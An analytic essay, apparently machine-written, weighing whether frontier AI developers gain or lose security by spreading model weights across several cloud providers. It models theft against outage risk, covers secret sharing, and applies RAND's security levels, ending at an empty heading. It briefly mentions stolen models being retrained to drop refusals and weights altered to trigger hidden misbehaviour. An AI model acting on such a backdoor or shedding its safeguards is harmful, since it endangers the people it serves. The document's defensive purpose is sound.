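# Supplier diversification as a security benefit for frontier AI developers

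## What several cloud providers are said to do for security

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two of them, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), do most of their computing on machines rented from cloud providers, companies that sell computing capacity in data centres they run. The largest cloud providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Supplier diversification means buying computing capacity from several providers instead of one, and both developers now do this.

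Some people think using several cloud providers improves security. They argue that a developer can leave a provider that attackers have broken into, that no single provider's staff can decide the outcome, and that no single provider can easily pressure the developer. Others answer that each added provider gives thieves another place to steal the models. Judging between these views requires knowing what can be stolen and who can get access to it.

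### Model weights and the machines that hold them

A trained AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months, on many thousands of chips, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, a thief would still need software that matches its design and many expensive chips, which would stop most lone criminals but hardly hinder a state.

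A developer cannot recall stolen model weights or disable them like a stolen password, because they run on any suitable machine with no connection to the developer. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The thief can pass copies on, or train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Account bans and monitoring, which developers use against misuse by their own customers, do not work on a copy that runs elsewhere.

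Security specialists aim for confidentiality (keeping something secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable). Theft is a failure of confidentiality. An attacker who changes the weights so that the model misbehaves on a hidden cue damages integrity. A power cut damages availability, and so does a provider that locks the developer out. A second provider can improve one of these and worsen another, so a claim that it makes the developer "more secure" is unclear unless it specifies which aim is meant.

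A cloud provider's staff and contractors have physical access to its servers, so they can open one, remove a drive or attach a device. The provider also usually manages updates to firmware, the low-level software inside chips, drives and network cards. Firmware starts before anything the customer installs and remains when the customer wipes everything else. If someone tampers with it, it can read data passing through the hardware or misreport the state of the machine.

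Most of the provider's power lies in the control plane, the management software that creates, moves and inspects customers' machines. An administrator who misuses it can copy a disk or reroute traffic remotely. The provider also runs the account system that checks who is logging in, and often the service that stores the encryption keys. A support worker who can reset the developer's administrator account may need no other access to compromise the developer's systems.

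A developer can limit a cloud provider's access to its weights by encrypting them in storage with keys the provider does not hold. But ordinary chips must compute on unencrypted weights, which are therefore readable in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing hardware is designed to close this gap by keeping data encrypted in memory and shielding it from the machine's operator. Amazon (2026) advertises "zero operator access at the chip" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which it made generally available in July 2026. This is a vendor's promise about one layer, and it does not establish who can change the firmware or reset an account. Amazon's other assurances about OpenAI's models mostly cover customers' prompts and outputs rather than the developer's weights.

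### Renting machines, hosting a model, selling access

When a developer rents capacity, it installs its own software on the provider's machines and decides which of its employees may log in, while the provider still controls the layers beneath that software.

A cloud provider has a larger role when it runs a hosted model platform, a service through which its customers use a developer's model, because it also operates the software that runs the model. Amazon Bedrock is the best-documented case. When OpenAI (2026) brought its models to Bedrock, it told users of its coding tool Codex that Bedrock would process all their data. Amazon runs the GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that runs trained models, so the weights must be somewhere Amazon's software can load them. Engineers who maintain that software become provider insiders, people with legitimate access who could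 misuse that access, and they work closer to the model than the staff of a provider that only rents out machines.

Some deals involve neither. In November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for companies, on the AWS Marketplace, a software store. Buyers get the same product directly from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026). Such a sale need not create a new copy of the weights. News reports tend to describe all three arrangements as a model "coming to" a cloud, but their security implications differ greatly.

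### The claim and the objection

The simplest security argument for using several cloud providers is that a developer can leave one that has been compromised. Suppose a developer learns that attackers control part of its only provider's network. It must either keep running on machines it no longer trusts or switch off a service that millions of people use. Switching off would be so disruptive that the developer has a strong incentive to believe the provider's reassurances. If the same models already run elsewhere, the developer can move its traffic, delete its data from the compromised provider and revoke its keys there. Leaving cannot undo a theft that has already happened, and it requires spare capacity elsewhere and contracts that permit the move.

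Using several providers is also said to reduce the risk from poor security culture and malicious insiders before anything goes wrong. Providers differ in how fast they fix flaws, how carefully they vet staff and whether they listen to engineers who raise concerns. If a developer relies on one provider, that provider's practices limit its security, however good its own staff are. A developer with several can train an unreleased model at the provider it trusts most and send less sensitive work to the others. A malicious insider at one provider can then sabotage or halt only part of the developer's work. This is a good argument about integrity and availability. It works for confidentiality only if the weaker providers never receive the important weights, since a thief needs only one complete copy.

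Using several providers is also said to reduce coercive leverage, which is a provider's ability to make the developer comply by threatening to withhold or degrade something it needs. A sole provider could ask for things that weaken security, such as deeper access to the developer's systems or an end to awkward audits, and a developer that can turn to another provider can refuse. Anthropic's circumstances lend some support to this worry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers, and Anthropic warned in its share-sale prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

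The objection is that diversification enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the places, accounts, machines and people through which an attacker could get in. Every provider that runs a model needs a complete copy of it, so an attacker can ignore the strong providers and go for the weakest. Diversification also creates targets that a single-provider developer would not have: channels that carry weights from one provider to another, extra sets of accounts, and software that spans all the providers. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building a layer of software that assigns work to four families of chips at different providers. An attacker who took over a layer like that might gain a path towards every provider it connects to.

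Timing also supports the objection, because a developer can leave a provider, compare it with its rivals or bargain with it only after the relationship begins, when the provider may already hold the weights. If confidentiality is the main concern, as it is for anyone who thinks a stolen frontier model could do grave harm, these benefits come late. The claim is stronger for availability and leverage, since a second supplier clearly helps with both and needs a copy of the weights to do so.

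### The reasons the developers give

Developers and the analysts who follow them publicly explain these deals mostly in terms of capacity, resilience and sales. When Anthropic announced a larger agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it wrote that growth had strained its infrastructure and hurt reliability at peak hours, and presented new capacity and a mix of chips as the remedy. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic scrambling to meet demand it had not expected. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, credits Anthropic with having "deliberately diversified", but in his interview with Lauricella, in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he says the benefit is room for error if new data centres open late.

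OpenAI explains its cloud deals in terms of customers. Colleen Kapase, who runs its partnerships, told Haranas that cloud marketplaces mean "scale". The security mentioned in that interview is that of the buyers, whose information stays inside their own companies. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, likewise treats OpenAI's October deal with Google as a way to reach companies where they already keep their data.

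Anthropic's prospectus comes closer to the security claim. According to Forlini, besides warning about suppliers' priorities, it says that the software layer reduces dependence on any one supplier and that suppliers may "gain insight" into how Anthropic's business runs. These points are about leverage and commercial secrets, and they fall short of the claim that a developer with more providers is harder to steal from.

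A deal made for capacity can still improve security, but a developer that urgently needs chips will choose a provider that has them, which may not be the one it would have chosen for its guards, firmware and staff. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion agreement with Volta, a cloud company that had just launched (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). A company that new has almost no security record to examine.

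### Who supplies whom

By December 2026 the two developers' suppliers overlapped heavily. An attacker who got deep inside Amazon, Google or Microsoft would be in a network, and possibly a building, that serves both developers.

| Provider | Anthropic's computing | Sells Claude through | OpenAI's computing | Sells OpenAI's models through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Training (primary provider) and running | Bedrock | Running, on Bedrock | Bedrock, AWS Marketplace |
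| Google | Yes | Vertex AI | Running, in five countries | Model Garden, at pilot stage |
| Microsoft | Yes | Foundry | Yes (primary provider) | Azure |
| Oracle | – | – | Yes | Oracle Marketplace |
| CoreWeave | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| SpaceX | Yes | – | – | – |
| Volta, Nscale, Lambda | Yes | – | – | – |

A plain "yes" marks capacity for which the split between training models and running them is unclear. The split matters because a training site holds models that no customer has seen yet. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. Most of its computing spending therefore goes to the part of the business that outsiders know least about.

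Anthropic calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" for critical work and uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. In April 2026 it agreed to spend over $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates that deal to 20 April, an agreement with Google and Broadcom for Google's TPU chips to 6 April, and a $30 billion commitment to Azure to 18 November 2025. Anthropic and Google announced a separate cloud deal in October 2025 that reportedly covers up to a million of Google's chips. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Google's filings include this deal only within a total, as Amazon's do with the AWS deal, while some far smaller suppliers disclose their contracts by name.

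SpaceX is one supplier that competes with its customer. Under agreements made in May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026). Either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. When it filed the prospectus, SpaceX was training Grok 5, a competitor to Claude, at Colossus II. After further deals, Anthropic had access by October to as much as $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini.

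Anthropic's cloud purchases are less diversified than its long list of providers suggests. Kahn puts its future purchases at $475 billion or more, of which at least $389.9 billion, roughly four-fifths, goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Since about the end of September 2026 it has also signed leases for its own data centres, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, though outside partners will manage the sites. Google is also involved in Anthropic's data-centre expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes loans for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, with Google offering conditional support if Fluidstack, the tenant, stops paying rent.

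Azure was OpenAI's exclusive provider of data-centre infrastructure until January 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). That year OpenAI joined SoftBank and Oracle in the $500 billion Stargate data-centre programme, signed with CoreWeave, and in May closed a deal with Google. Google's machines were to support ChatGPT and OpenAI's API in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*.

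Selling through other clouds took longer, because Microsoft held exclusive rights. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The terms also let Microsoft keep rights to OpenAI's models, including model weights, until 2032. Those rights would stand even if OpenAI moved every workload off Azure, which limits how complete an exit from Microsoft could be.

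The exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence had become non-exclusive and that OpenAI could now serve all its products on any cloud, though Azure remained its primary provider and would normally get new products first. OpenAI's models appeared on Amazon Bedrock in limited preview the next day. In August, Amazon added a model trained specially for cybersecurity work, which only approved customers could use. It added GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 8 September. Bedrock had no OpenAI frontier models before the exclusivity ended, but within five months it offered some of those a thief would most want.

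Oracle has a smaller role in sales, as a purchasing route. In June OpenAI (2026) let Oracle's customers spend their existing cloud credits on its models. On 21 October OpenAI announced that its models would enter Google Cloud's Model Garden, a catalogue of models for Google's customers. A month later Kapase described the Google business as "a few pilots with a few customers". But OpenAI's models have run on Google's cloud since the 2025 agreement, so Google became part of the attack surface more than a year before the October announcement.

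## Estimating how another provider changes the risk

Placing a model with one more cloud provider raises the risk of theft and lowers the risk of losing service. Given some assumed numbers, a developer can estimate both changes with elementary probability.

### Theft from any provider, loss of every provider

Let p be the chance that someone steals the weights from a given provider within a year. The provider keeps them safe with probability 1 − p. Suppose that every provider holds a full copy and that thefts are independent, meaning that a theft at one provider makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. The weights stay secret only if all n providers keep them safe, so:

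chance of theft from at least one provider = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For availability, let p instead be the chance that a provider becomes unusable at some time in the year, whether through a fire, an attack or a dispute. The service stops entirely only if every provider fails:

chance of losing all providers = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Strictly, this is the chance that all the providers fail within the same year. The chance of losing them all at once is lower, because short outages would rarely overlap.

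If both risks are 2% a year at every provider, moving from one provider to three almost triples the developer's risk of theft, from 2% to 5.88% (1 − 0.98³). It also cuts the risk of total loss by a factor of 2,500, from 2% to 0.0008% (0.02³). The 2% figure is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real company.

The second provider brings nearly all of the availability gain. It cuts the risk of total loss from 2% to 0.04%, and a third can remove only what is left. But the third adds almost as much theft risk as the second did, about two percentage points. On these figures a developer that wants a backup has a good case for two providers and a poor one for five, unless it needs all five for capacity. (A backup also needs enough spare machines to take over the work, which this calculation ignores.)

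Diversification might also make each provider safer, for instance because a developer with alternatives can demand better protection. But if the theft risk with one provider is 2%, using three would keep the total risk at 2% only if each provider's risk fell by two-thirds, to about 0.67%.

### Providers that fail together

Assuming that providers fail independently is optimistic, because a single fault or attack can hit several that share something, such as a chip design or a piece of software. This is called a common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each provider's 2% annual risk comes from causes that hit all of them at once. Each year then carries a 0.2% chance of a shared event, and each provider has a separate 1.8% risk.

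| Providers, each at an assumed 2% a year | Theft, if independent | Total loss, if independent | Theft, if a tenth is common-cause | Total loss, if a tenth is common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two | 3.96% | 0.04% | 3.76% | 0.23% |
| Three | 5.88% | 0.0008% | 5.49% | 0.20% |

With three providers, theft from at least one becomes slightly less likely (1 − 0.998 × 0.982³, or 5.49%), because some of the thefts now coincide. Total loss becomes about 250 times as likely, at 0.20%. Nearly all of that 0.20% comes from the shared event, so adding a fourth or fifth provider with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

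Some limits hold however the providers' risks are linked. Theft from at least one provider cannot be less likely than theft from the riskiest of them, or more likely than all their risks added together. Total loss cannot be more likely than the failure of the most reliable provider. If three providers each have a 2% risk of theft and a 2% risk of failure, the risk of theft from at least one is between 2% and 6%, and the risk of total loss is between zero and 2%. A wrong guess about the links can distort the theft estimate by a factor of three at most, but it can make the estimate of total loss thousands of times too low. Anyone who argues that diversification improves availability therefore has to know what the providers share.

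*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), prompted by concern about Microsoft Windows, warned that a software monoculture, in which nearly every computer runs the same system, lets a single attack spread to all of them. It distinguished redundancy from diversification. Redundancy means having spares, which protect against random faults but do little against cascade failure, where each infected machine attacks the next, because the spares have the same flaw. Protecting against cascade failure requires diversification, which means using machines of different kinds. By this reasoning, three cloud providers that depend on the same vulnerable component are spares for one another, and the developer has diversified less than its list of suppliers suggests.

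The same mistake can occur in the arithmetic. In 2005 a reader commenting on Schneier's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* objected to a calculation that multiplied together each computer's chance of escaping infection. The reader pointed out that administrators install the same software with the same patches on every machine, so the chances are not independent and multiplying them is invalid.

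Commercial interests surrounded the 2003 report. The trade group that published it had criticised Microsoft before, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*. Its lead author, Daniel Geer, lost his job at a security consultancy that counted Microsoft as a major customer, according to a later account on Slashdot, a technology news site. But the strongest objections concerned cost and skill. Arguing against Geer in a printed exchange, *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith observed that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect in one of them. They standardise because every extra type costs money to buy, run and maintain.

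Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report with six others, came to share some of these doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) wrote that computers running the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He thought that experts could secure one operating system far better than less expert staff could secure two. He also thought using two operating systems gives little of the protection that growing hundreds of varieties gives a potato crop, and that a mixed network is open to attack through any of its parts. In *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, Rich (2010) described a trade-off in which diversity makes a single catastrophic failure less likely by enlarging the attack surface.

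Schneier's point about skill matters for the theft formula because a developer's security team has to learn each provider's systems. Suppose that adding a second provider leaves the team with too little time for each, and the theft risk at both rises from 2% to 3%. The combined risk is then 5.91%, slightly more than the 5.88% for three well-run providers at 2% each.

In their monoculture argument, Geer and colleagues recommended diversity for the mass of ordinary computers, where attacks cascade, rather than for assets like model weights. They thought a society could concentrate its people and training on defending unique, valuable targets. In the later exchange, Geer added replication as a defence for such targets, citing airport radar, a payments network and navigation satellites. The public needs those systems to keep working, so adding a spare makes them safer. Model weights also have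 to stay secret, and each extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal them.

### The weakest link, and adding as opposed to replacing

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian builds on work that Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983 and uses a walled city to explain three main ways a system's safety can depend on several parties. In the weakest-link case, the enemy can climb over the lowest point of the wall, so the builder who does least decides the outcome. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so the builder who does most decides the outcome. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on everyone's combined work. Keeping copied weights secret is close to the weakest-link case, while keeping a service running on at least one provider is close to the best-shot case.

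Varian then considers parties that each choose their effort by weighing their own benefit against their own cost. In a weakest-link system, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so no party has a reason to work harder than the one that gains least from safety relative to its cost. Adding parties makes no difference if all of them are identical, but if they differ, each new one may have even less to gain on that measure, and the system becomes less reliable as it grows.

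Cloud providers protect many customers at once, so they are unlikely to neglect their ordinary security just because one developer also uses a weaker rival. The theory applies better to special measures for a single developer's weights, such as a separately guarded hall. A provider has less reason to pay for such a hall if the same weights are stored in an ordinary one elsewhere. Varian finds that a standard of due care, with payment owed by whoever falls below it, solves this problem, whereas making parties pay whenever the system fails generally does not. For a developer, the nearest equivalent would be to write the same minimum requirements into every provider's contract.

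The theft formula gives a higher risk than the weakest-link model because a strong provider can still suffer a theft in a year when the weak one does not. If a developer adds a provider with an assumed theft risk of 6% to one at 2%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.94, or 7.88%, compared with 6% for the weak provider alone.

Replacing a provider, unlike adding one, can lower the risk. A developer that moves everything from the 6% provider to the 2% provider, and deletes what it left behind, cuts its theft risk from 6% to 2%. If it leaves a copy of the weights at the old provider, its risk rises to 7.88%. Even a full replacement involves some overlap, and the developer bears both risks while both providers hold the weights. Commitments like Anthropic's make replacement harder, because a developer that must pay an old supplier anyway has a reason to keep using it.

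In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if its ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacks continue anyway. A state that badly wants a frontier model probably has the lower ratio, so p is likely to rise with the value of the weights. Attackers also choose which provider to attack. An attacker with the resources for only one serious attempt would pick the 6% provider, and the developer's risk would be 6% instead of 7.88%. The formula is a better guide if several groups are trying, or if one has the resources to try every provider.

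### Where each model sits

A model's theft risk depends only on the places that hold it. In the earlier example of providers with 2% and 6% risks, an unreleased model kept only at the better provider has a 2% risk, however many other suppliers the developer uses. A model that customers use through both providers has a 7.88% risk. The 2% figure holds only if an intruder at the weaker provider cannot reach the stronger one through accounts or software that connect them. The developer also has to accept the availability risk of using a single provider, with no backup, while the model trains.

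Storing models at separate providers limits how many a thief can take at once. Suppose a developer has three equally valuable models and can use three providers, each with a 2% annual chance of theft. If all the models are at one provider, there is a 2% chance that all three are stolen. If each provider holds a different model, the chance of losing at least one rises to 5.88%, but the chance of losing all three falls to 0.0008%. The average number of models stolen is 0.06 a year either way. Separation therefore helps a developer that could survive losing one model but not all of them. It doesn't help a developer with one model that matters far more than the rest. That developer should put its most important model wherever p is lowest.

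### Splitting the weights instead of copying them

So far every provider has held complete copies of the models it was given. Secret sharing can avoid this for stored data by cutting a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them. To split a secret number between two providers, a developer gives one a random number and the other the secret minus that random number. Each provider holds only a random-looking number, and adding the two restores the secret. More flexible schemes make the secret the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and give each provider a different point on the line. Any two providers can combine their points to find the line and thus the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret.

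In *DEPSKY* (2011), Bessani, Correia and colleagues used this idea to build a "cloud-of-clouds". Their software encrypts a file with a random key, splits the key by secret sharing, and cuts the encrypted file into coded blocks. Each cloud receives one share of the key and one block. There are usually four clouds, and any two hold enough to rebuild the file, but no single provider can read it. Because each block is half the size of the original file, storage costs about twice as much as with one cloud. The team tested the system for a month on four commercial services, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, and found that data was more available through the system than through the individual clouds.

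A thief has to break into two of the four clouds. If each has the assumed 2% annual chance of theft, the chance that at least two suffer a theft in the same year is 0.23%, compared with 7.76% if every cloud held a full copy. The design also keeps data available and correct as long as no more than one cloud misbehaves, so the chance of losing that guarantee is 0.23% too. Secret sharing thus lowers both risks, as long as the clouds do not share a weakness. Bessani and colleagues rely on the clouds differing in location, administration and design to avoid this.

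A developer could store backups of its weights this way, but running the model is harder. In DepSky, the clouds only store data, and the customer rebuilds the file on its own computer. A developer that rents its chips has to rebuild the weights on the provider's machines, at each site that serves the model. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to scramble weights in chip memory, treats serving as a high-risk phase because the same weights stay unchanged through millions of requests on rented chips in shared data centres.

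Cryptographers can compute on shares without assembling them. Each party can add its own shares alone, but the parties have to exchange messages for multiplications and other steps, and a language model requires an enormous number of such steps. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) measured two of these methods on BERT-Base, a small language model with 110 million weights. Processing one input of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took between 33 and 232 seconds over long-distance links and from about one to eight seconds on a fast local network, not counting preparation that the parties can do in advance. But the method is secure only if the parties do not collude, which is hard to guarantee when one company runs all the servers in one building. Separate cloud providers would be the natural parties, but the distance between them makes the method slow.

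Such protocols are less practical for larger models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight of them and found that researchers had demonstrated only two on models with at least 7 billion weights, one of which took about five minutes per token. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) has since made a leading two-server method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster, but ordinary use would require a gain of several orders of magnitude. It also treats the weights as public by default, because it is designed to hide customers' prompts. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted data, but in the versions that Huang and colleagues tested, the weights stay readable on the server.

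Confidential computing hardware adds much less overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks measured it at below 7%. Every site still holds a full copy of the weights, though in encrypted memory, so the hardware can lower p at each provider but does not reduce the number of copies.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run a model at tolerable speed without giving any participant a complete copy. The model is divided by layers among many participants. A thief could still collect the pieces over time, so neighbours periodically multiply the weights where their pieces meet by a random matrix on one side and its inverse on the other. The two cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but pieces stolen before and after a change no longer fit together. With a change every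 30 seconds, the model ran about 3% slower. Repairing a set of mismatched pieces took at least 60% as much training data as training from scratch.

Long and colleagues tested models of about half a billion and one billion weights, and they had in mind a large crowd of volunteers rather than a few cloud companies. If a developer divided a model among three providers this way, with no spare pieces, the formulas for theft and outage would swap. A thief would have to compromise all three providers, a chance of 0.0008% at the assumed 2% for each, while the failure of any one would stop the model, a chance of 5.88%. Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012) formally describe this trade-off for stored data in *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*. Cutting information into more blocks makes theft harder but leaves more blocks whose loss would make the information useless. Spare pieces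 restore some availability but give thieves more pieces they could steal. The developer would also have to send every token's intermediate results from one company's network to another's.

### The numbers nobody has

All of these calculations depend on p, which is very hard to estimate from experience. A provider-year is one provider holding a developer's weights for one year. Even if the true risk were 26% a year, ten provider-years would pass without a theft about one time in twenty. Ruling out a risk of 2% with the same confidence would take roughly 150 provider-years without a theft, and by then the providers, attackers and models would all have changed. A record without thefts is also weak evidence when thieves can copy weights without anyone noticing. Common-cause failures are even harder to measure, because they are rarer and a provider may not know what it shares with its rivals.

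A developer can still reason usefully about ratios. If two providers have the same risks, using both instead of one raises the risk of theft by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of theft at one provider. It also lowers the risk of total loss by p(1 − p), where p is now the chance that one provider fails. If thefts and failures were equally likely, a second provider would be worth having only if a complete stoppage did more harm than a stolen model. If failures were ten times as likely as thefts, it would be worth having unless a theft did roughly ten times as much harm as a stoppage. Weaknesses shared by both providers would reduce the availability gain and weaken the case for a second one. People who think a stolen frontier model could help someone kill thousands will put the harm ratio far above ten, while those who see the weights mainly as a trade secret may put it below. Much of the disagreement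 over supplier diversification could therefore remain even if everyone agreed on both values of p.

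## Counting what each provider adds for an attacker

The theft formula treats each provider as a single risk. A developer can break that risk down by listing everything an attacker could use at a provider and noting which items grow in number when it adds another.

The relevant count is the number of separately defended places that hold the model's weights. Counting copies would be misleading because a busy service loads the same model into many groups of chips at one site, and each group holds a full copy. A thief who gets past the guards, accounts and software around one group has probably got past those around its neighbours too.

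Some items grow with every region (an area where a provider runs data centres), while others grow only with the number of providers.

| What an attacker could use | One more provider | One more region at the same provider |
|---|---|---|
| Places holding the weights | At least one more | One more |
| Control planes | One more | Mostly the same software |
| Administrator accounts | A new set | Few or none |
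| Links that carry weights | A channel between companies | A channel inside one company |
| Provider staff | A new workforce | New guards and technicians, mostly the same engineers |
| Security settings | A new set to learn | The same settings, applied again |
| The developer's own staff, sign-in system and code | Little change | Little change |

A developer that needs several gigawatts will fill many buildings whether it rents them from one company or five, so diversification doesn't account for all of them. Each additional provider clearly adds a control plane, a workforce, and a set of accounts and settings.

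The number of links between providers can grow faster than the number of providers. If each provider can send weights directly to every other, three providers need three links and five need ten. A developer with five providers could use only four links by sending all weights from a central store at one of them, but that store would be the best place for an attacker to break in.

Each provider also has its own rules for who may do what. *Industry Perception of Security Challenges with Identity Access Management Solutions* (2024) notes that providers differ in their support for multi-factor sign-in, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (2025), which covers failures in the hardware that guards encryption keys, gives fragmentation across clouds as one reason keys are hard to manage safely.

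A developer also has to repeat its monitoring at each provider. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, recorded the unsolicited traffic, including scans, that reached 336 internet addresses at five major cloud providers. The traffic varied with the provider rather than with geography. A developer that watched only its machines at one provider would therefore miss some of the scanning at another. Mass scanning is very different from a planned theft of weights, so the finding is better evidence about the work of monitoring than about the risk of theft.

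### RAND's advice on copies

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contains the most detailed public inventory of ways to steal a model. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-in. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, searched published accounts of real attacks and interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It included a vector if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

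The experts then helped score how feasible each vector would be for five grades of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. The scores are rounded summaries of opinion and do not measure how often attacks happen. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. For each grade of attacker, RAND defined a security level (SL) that should stop it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What RAND recommends for the weights |
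|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep them mainly in ordinary cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Centralise copies on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Use a small number of centrally managed locations and unshared machines |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolate storage and limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
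| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut storage off from all outside networks, except for copies in production use |

RAND's SL2 advice to centralise copies concerns the number of systems that hold them, not the number of companies, so it doesn't rule out using several providers. A developer could follow it with one closely watched cluster at each of three providers, or break it with thirty carelessly run regions at a single provider. Even at SL3, RAND accepts separate copies for training, research and production, as long as employees cannot make more at will.

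Using several providers does make SL3 more expensive. RAND recommends a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders, and suppliers whose security matches the developer's own. A developer with three providers has to arrange and check all of this three times. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights, but some insisted on a number in the low tens, which would be hard to achieve if engineers at several hosted model platforms needed access too.

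RAND's recommendations for SL5, the top security level, conflict almost directly with adding a second provider. RAND recommends strict limits on who supplies hardware and software, and it puts security far ahead of availability, the main benefit of a second provider. The developer would also have to move weights between companies without connecting the isolated networks that store them. However, RAND studied only the theft of weights, not integrity or availability, so it did not weigh the benefits of a second provider.

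Many of the 38 vectors hardly depend on the number of providers. An attacker who imitates a model by collecting its answers needs only a customer's access, and one who bribes the developer's own engineer may not need to attack a provider at all. But each added provider clearly creates more opportunities for physical break-ins, bribery of suppliers' staff, configuration mistakes, and what RAND calls additional, less secure copies. RAND's example of the last is Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment where attackers accessed them. A neglected copy at a developer's third provider would carry the same risk.

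### The highest level, and secrets smaller than weights

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. She argued that reaching SL5 would require radical simplification, because a more complex system has a larger attack surface. She left open whether a developer could keep serving a model to customers at that level.

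Spreading a model over several clouds makes the system more complex, which is a drawback for a developer trying to reach SL5. But if one provider cannot stop a state's top-priority operation, adding a second makes little difference to the outcome. The extra exposure matters more for attacks by criminals, insiders and less determined states, which a single well-run provider might have stopped.

Like weights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models are worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to cover them. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique could save a rival years. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five levels of protection that build on the levels for weights.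 A developer can confine weights to guarded servers, but techniques also exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Most of those places belong to the developer and stay the same when it adds a cloud provider. The exception is a provider that runs the model on its own software, as Amazon does with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, because its engineers presumably have to know something about how the model is built. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the knowledge it needs. Using several providers could help with this if each saw only part of the work, but a full backup provider has to be able to run the whole model.

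### Breaches at companies with one cloud and with several

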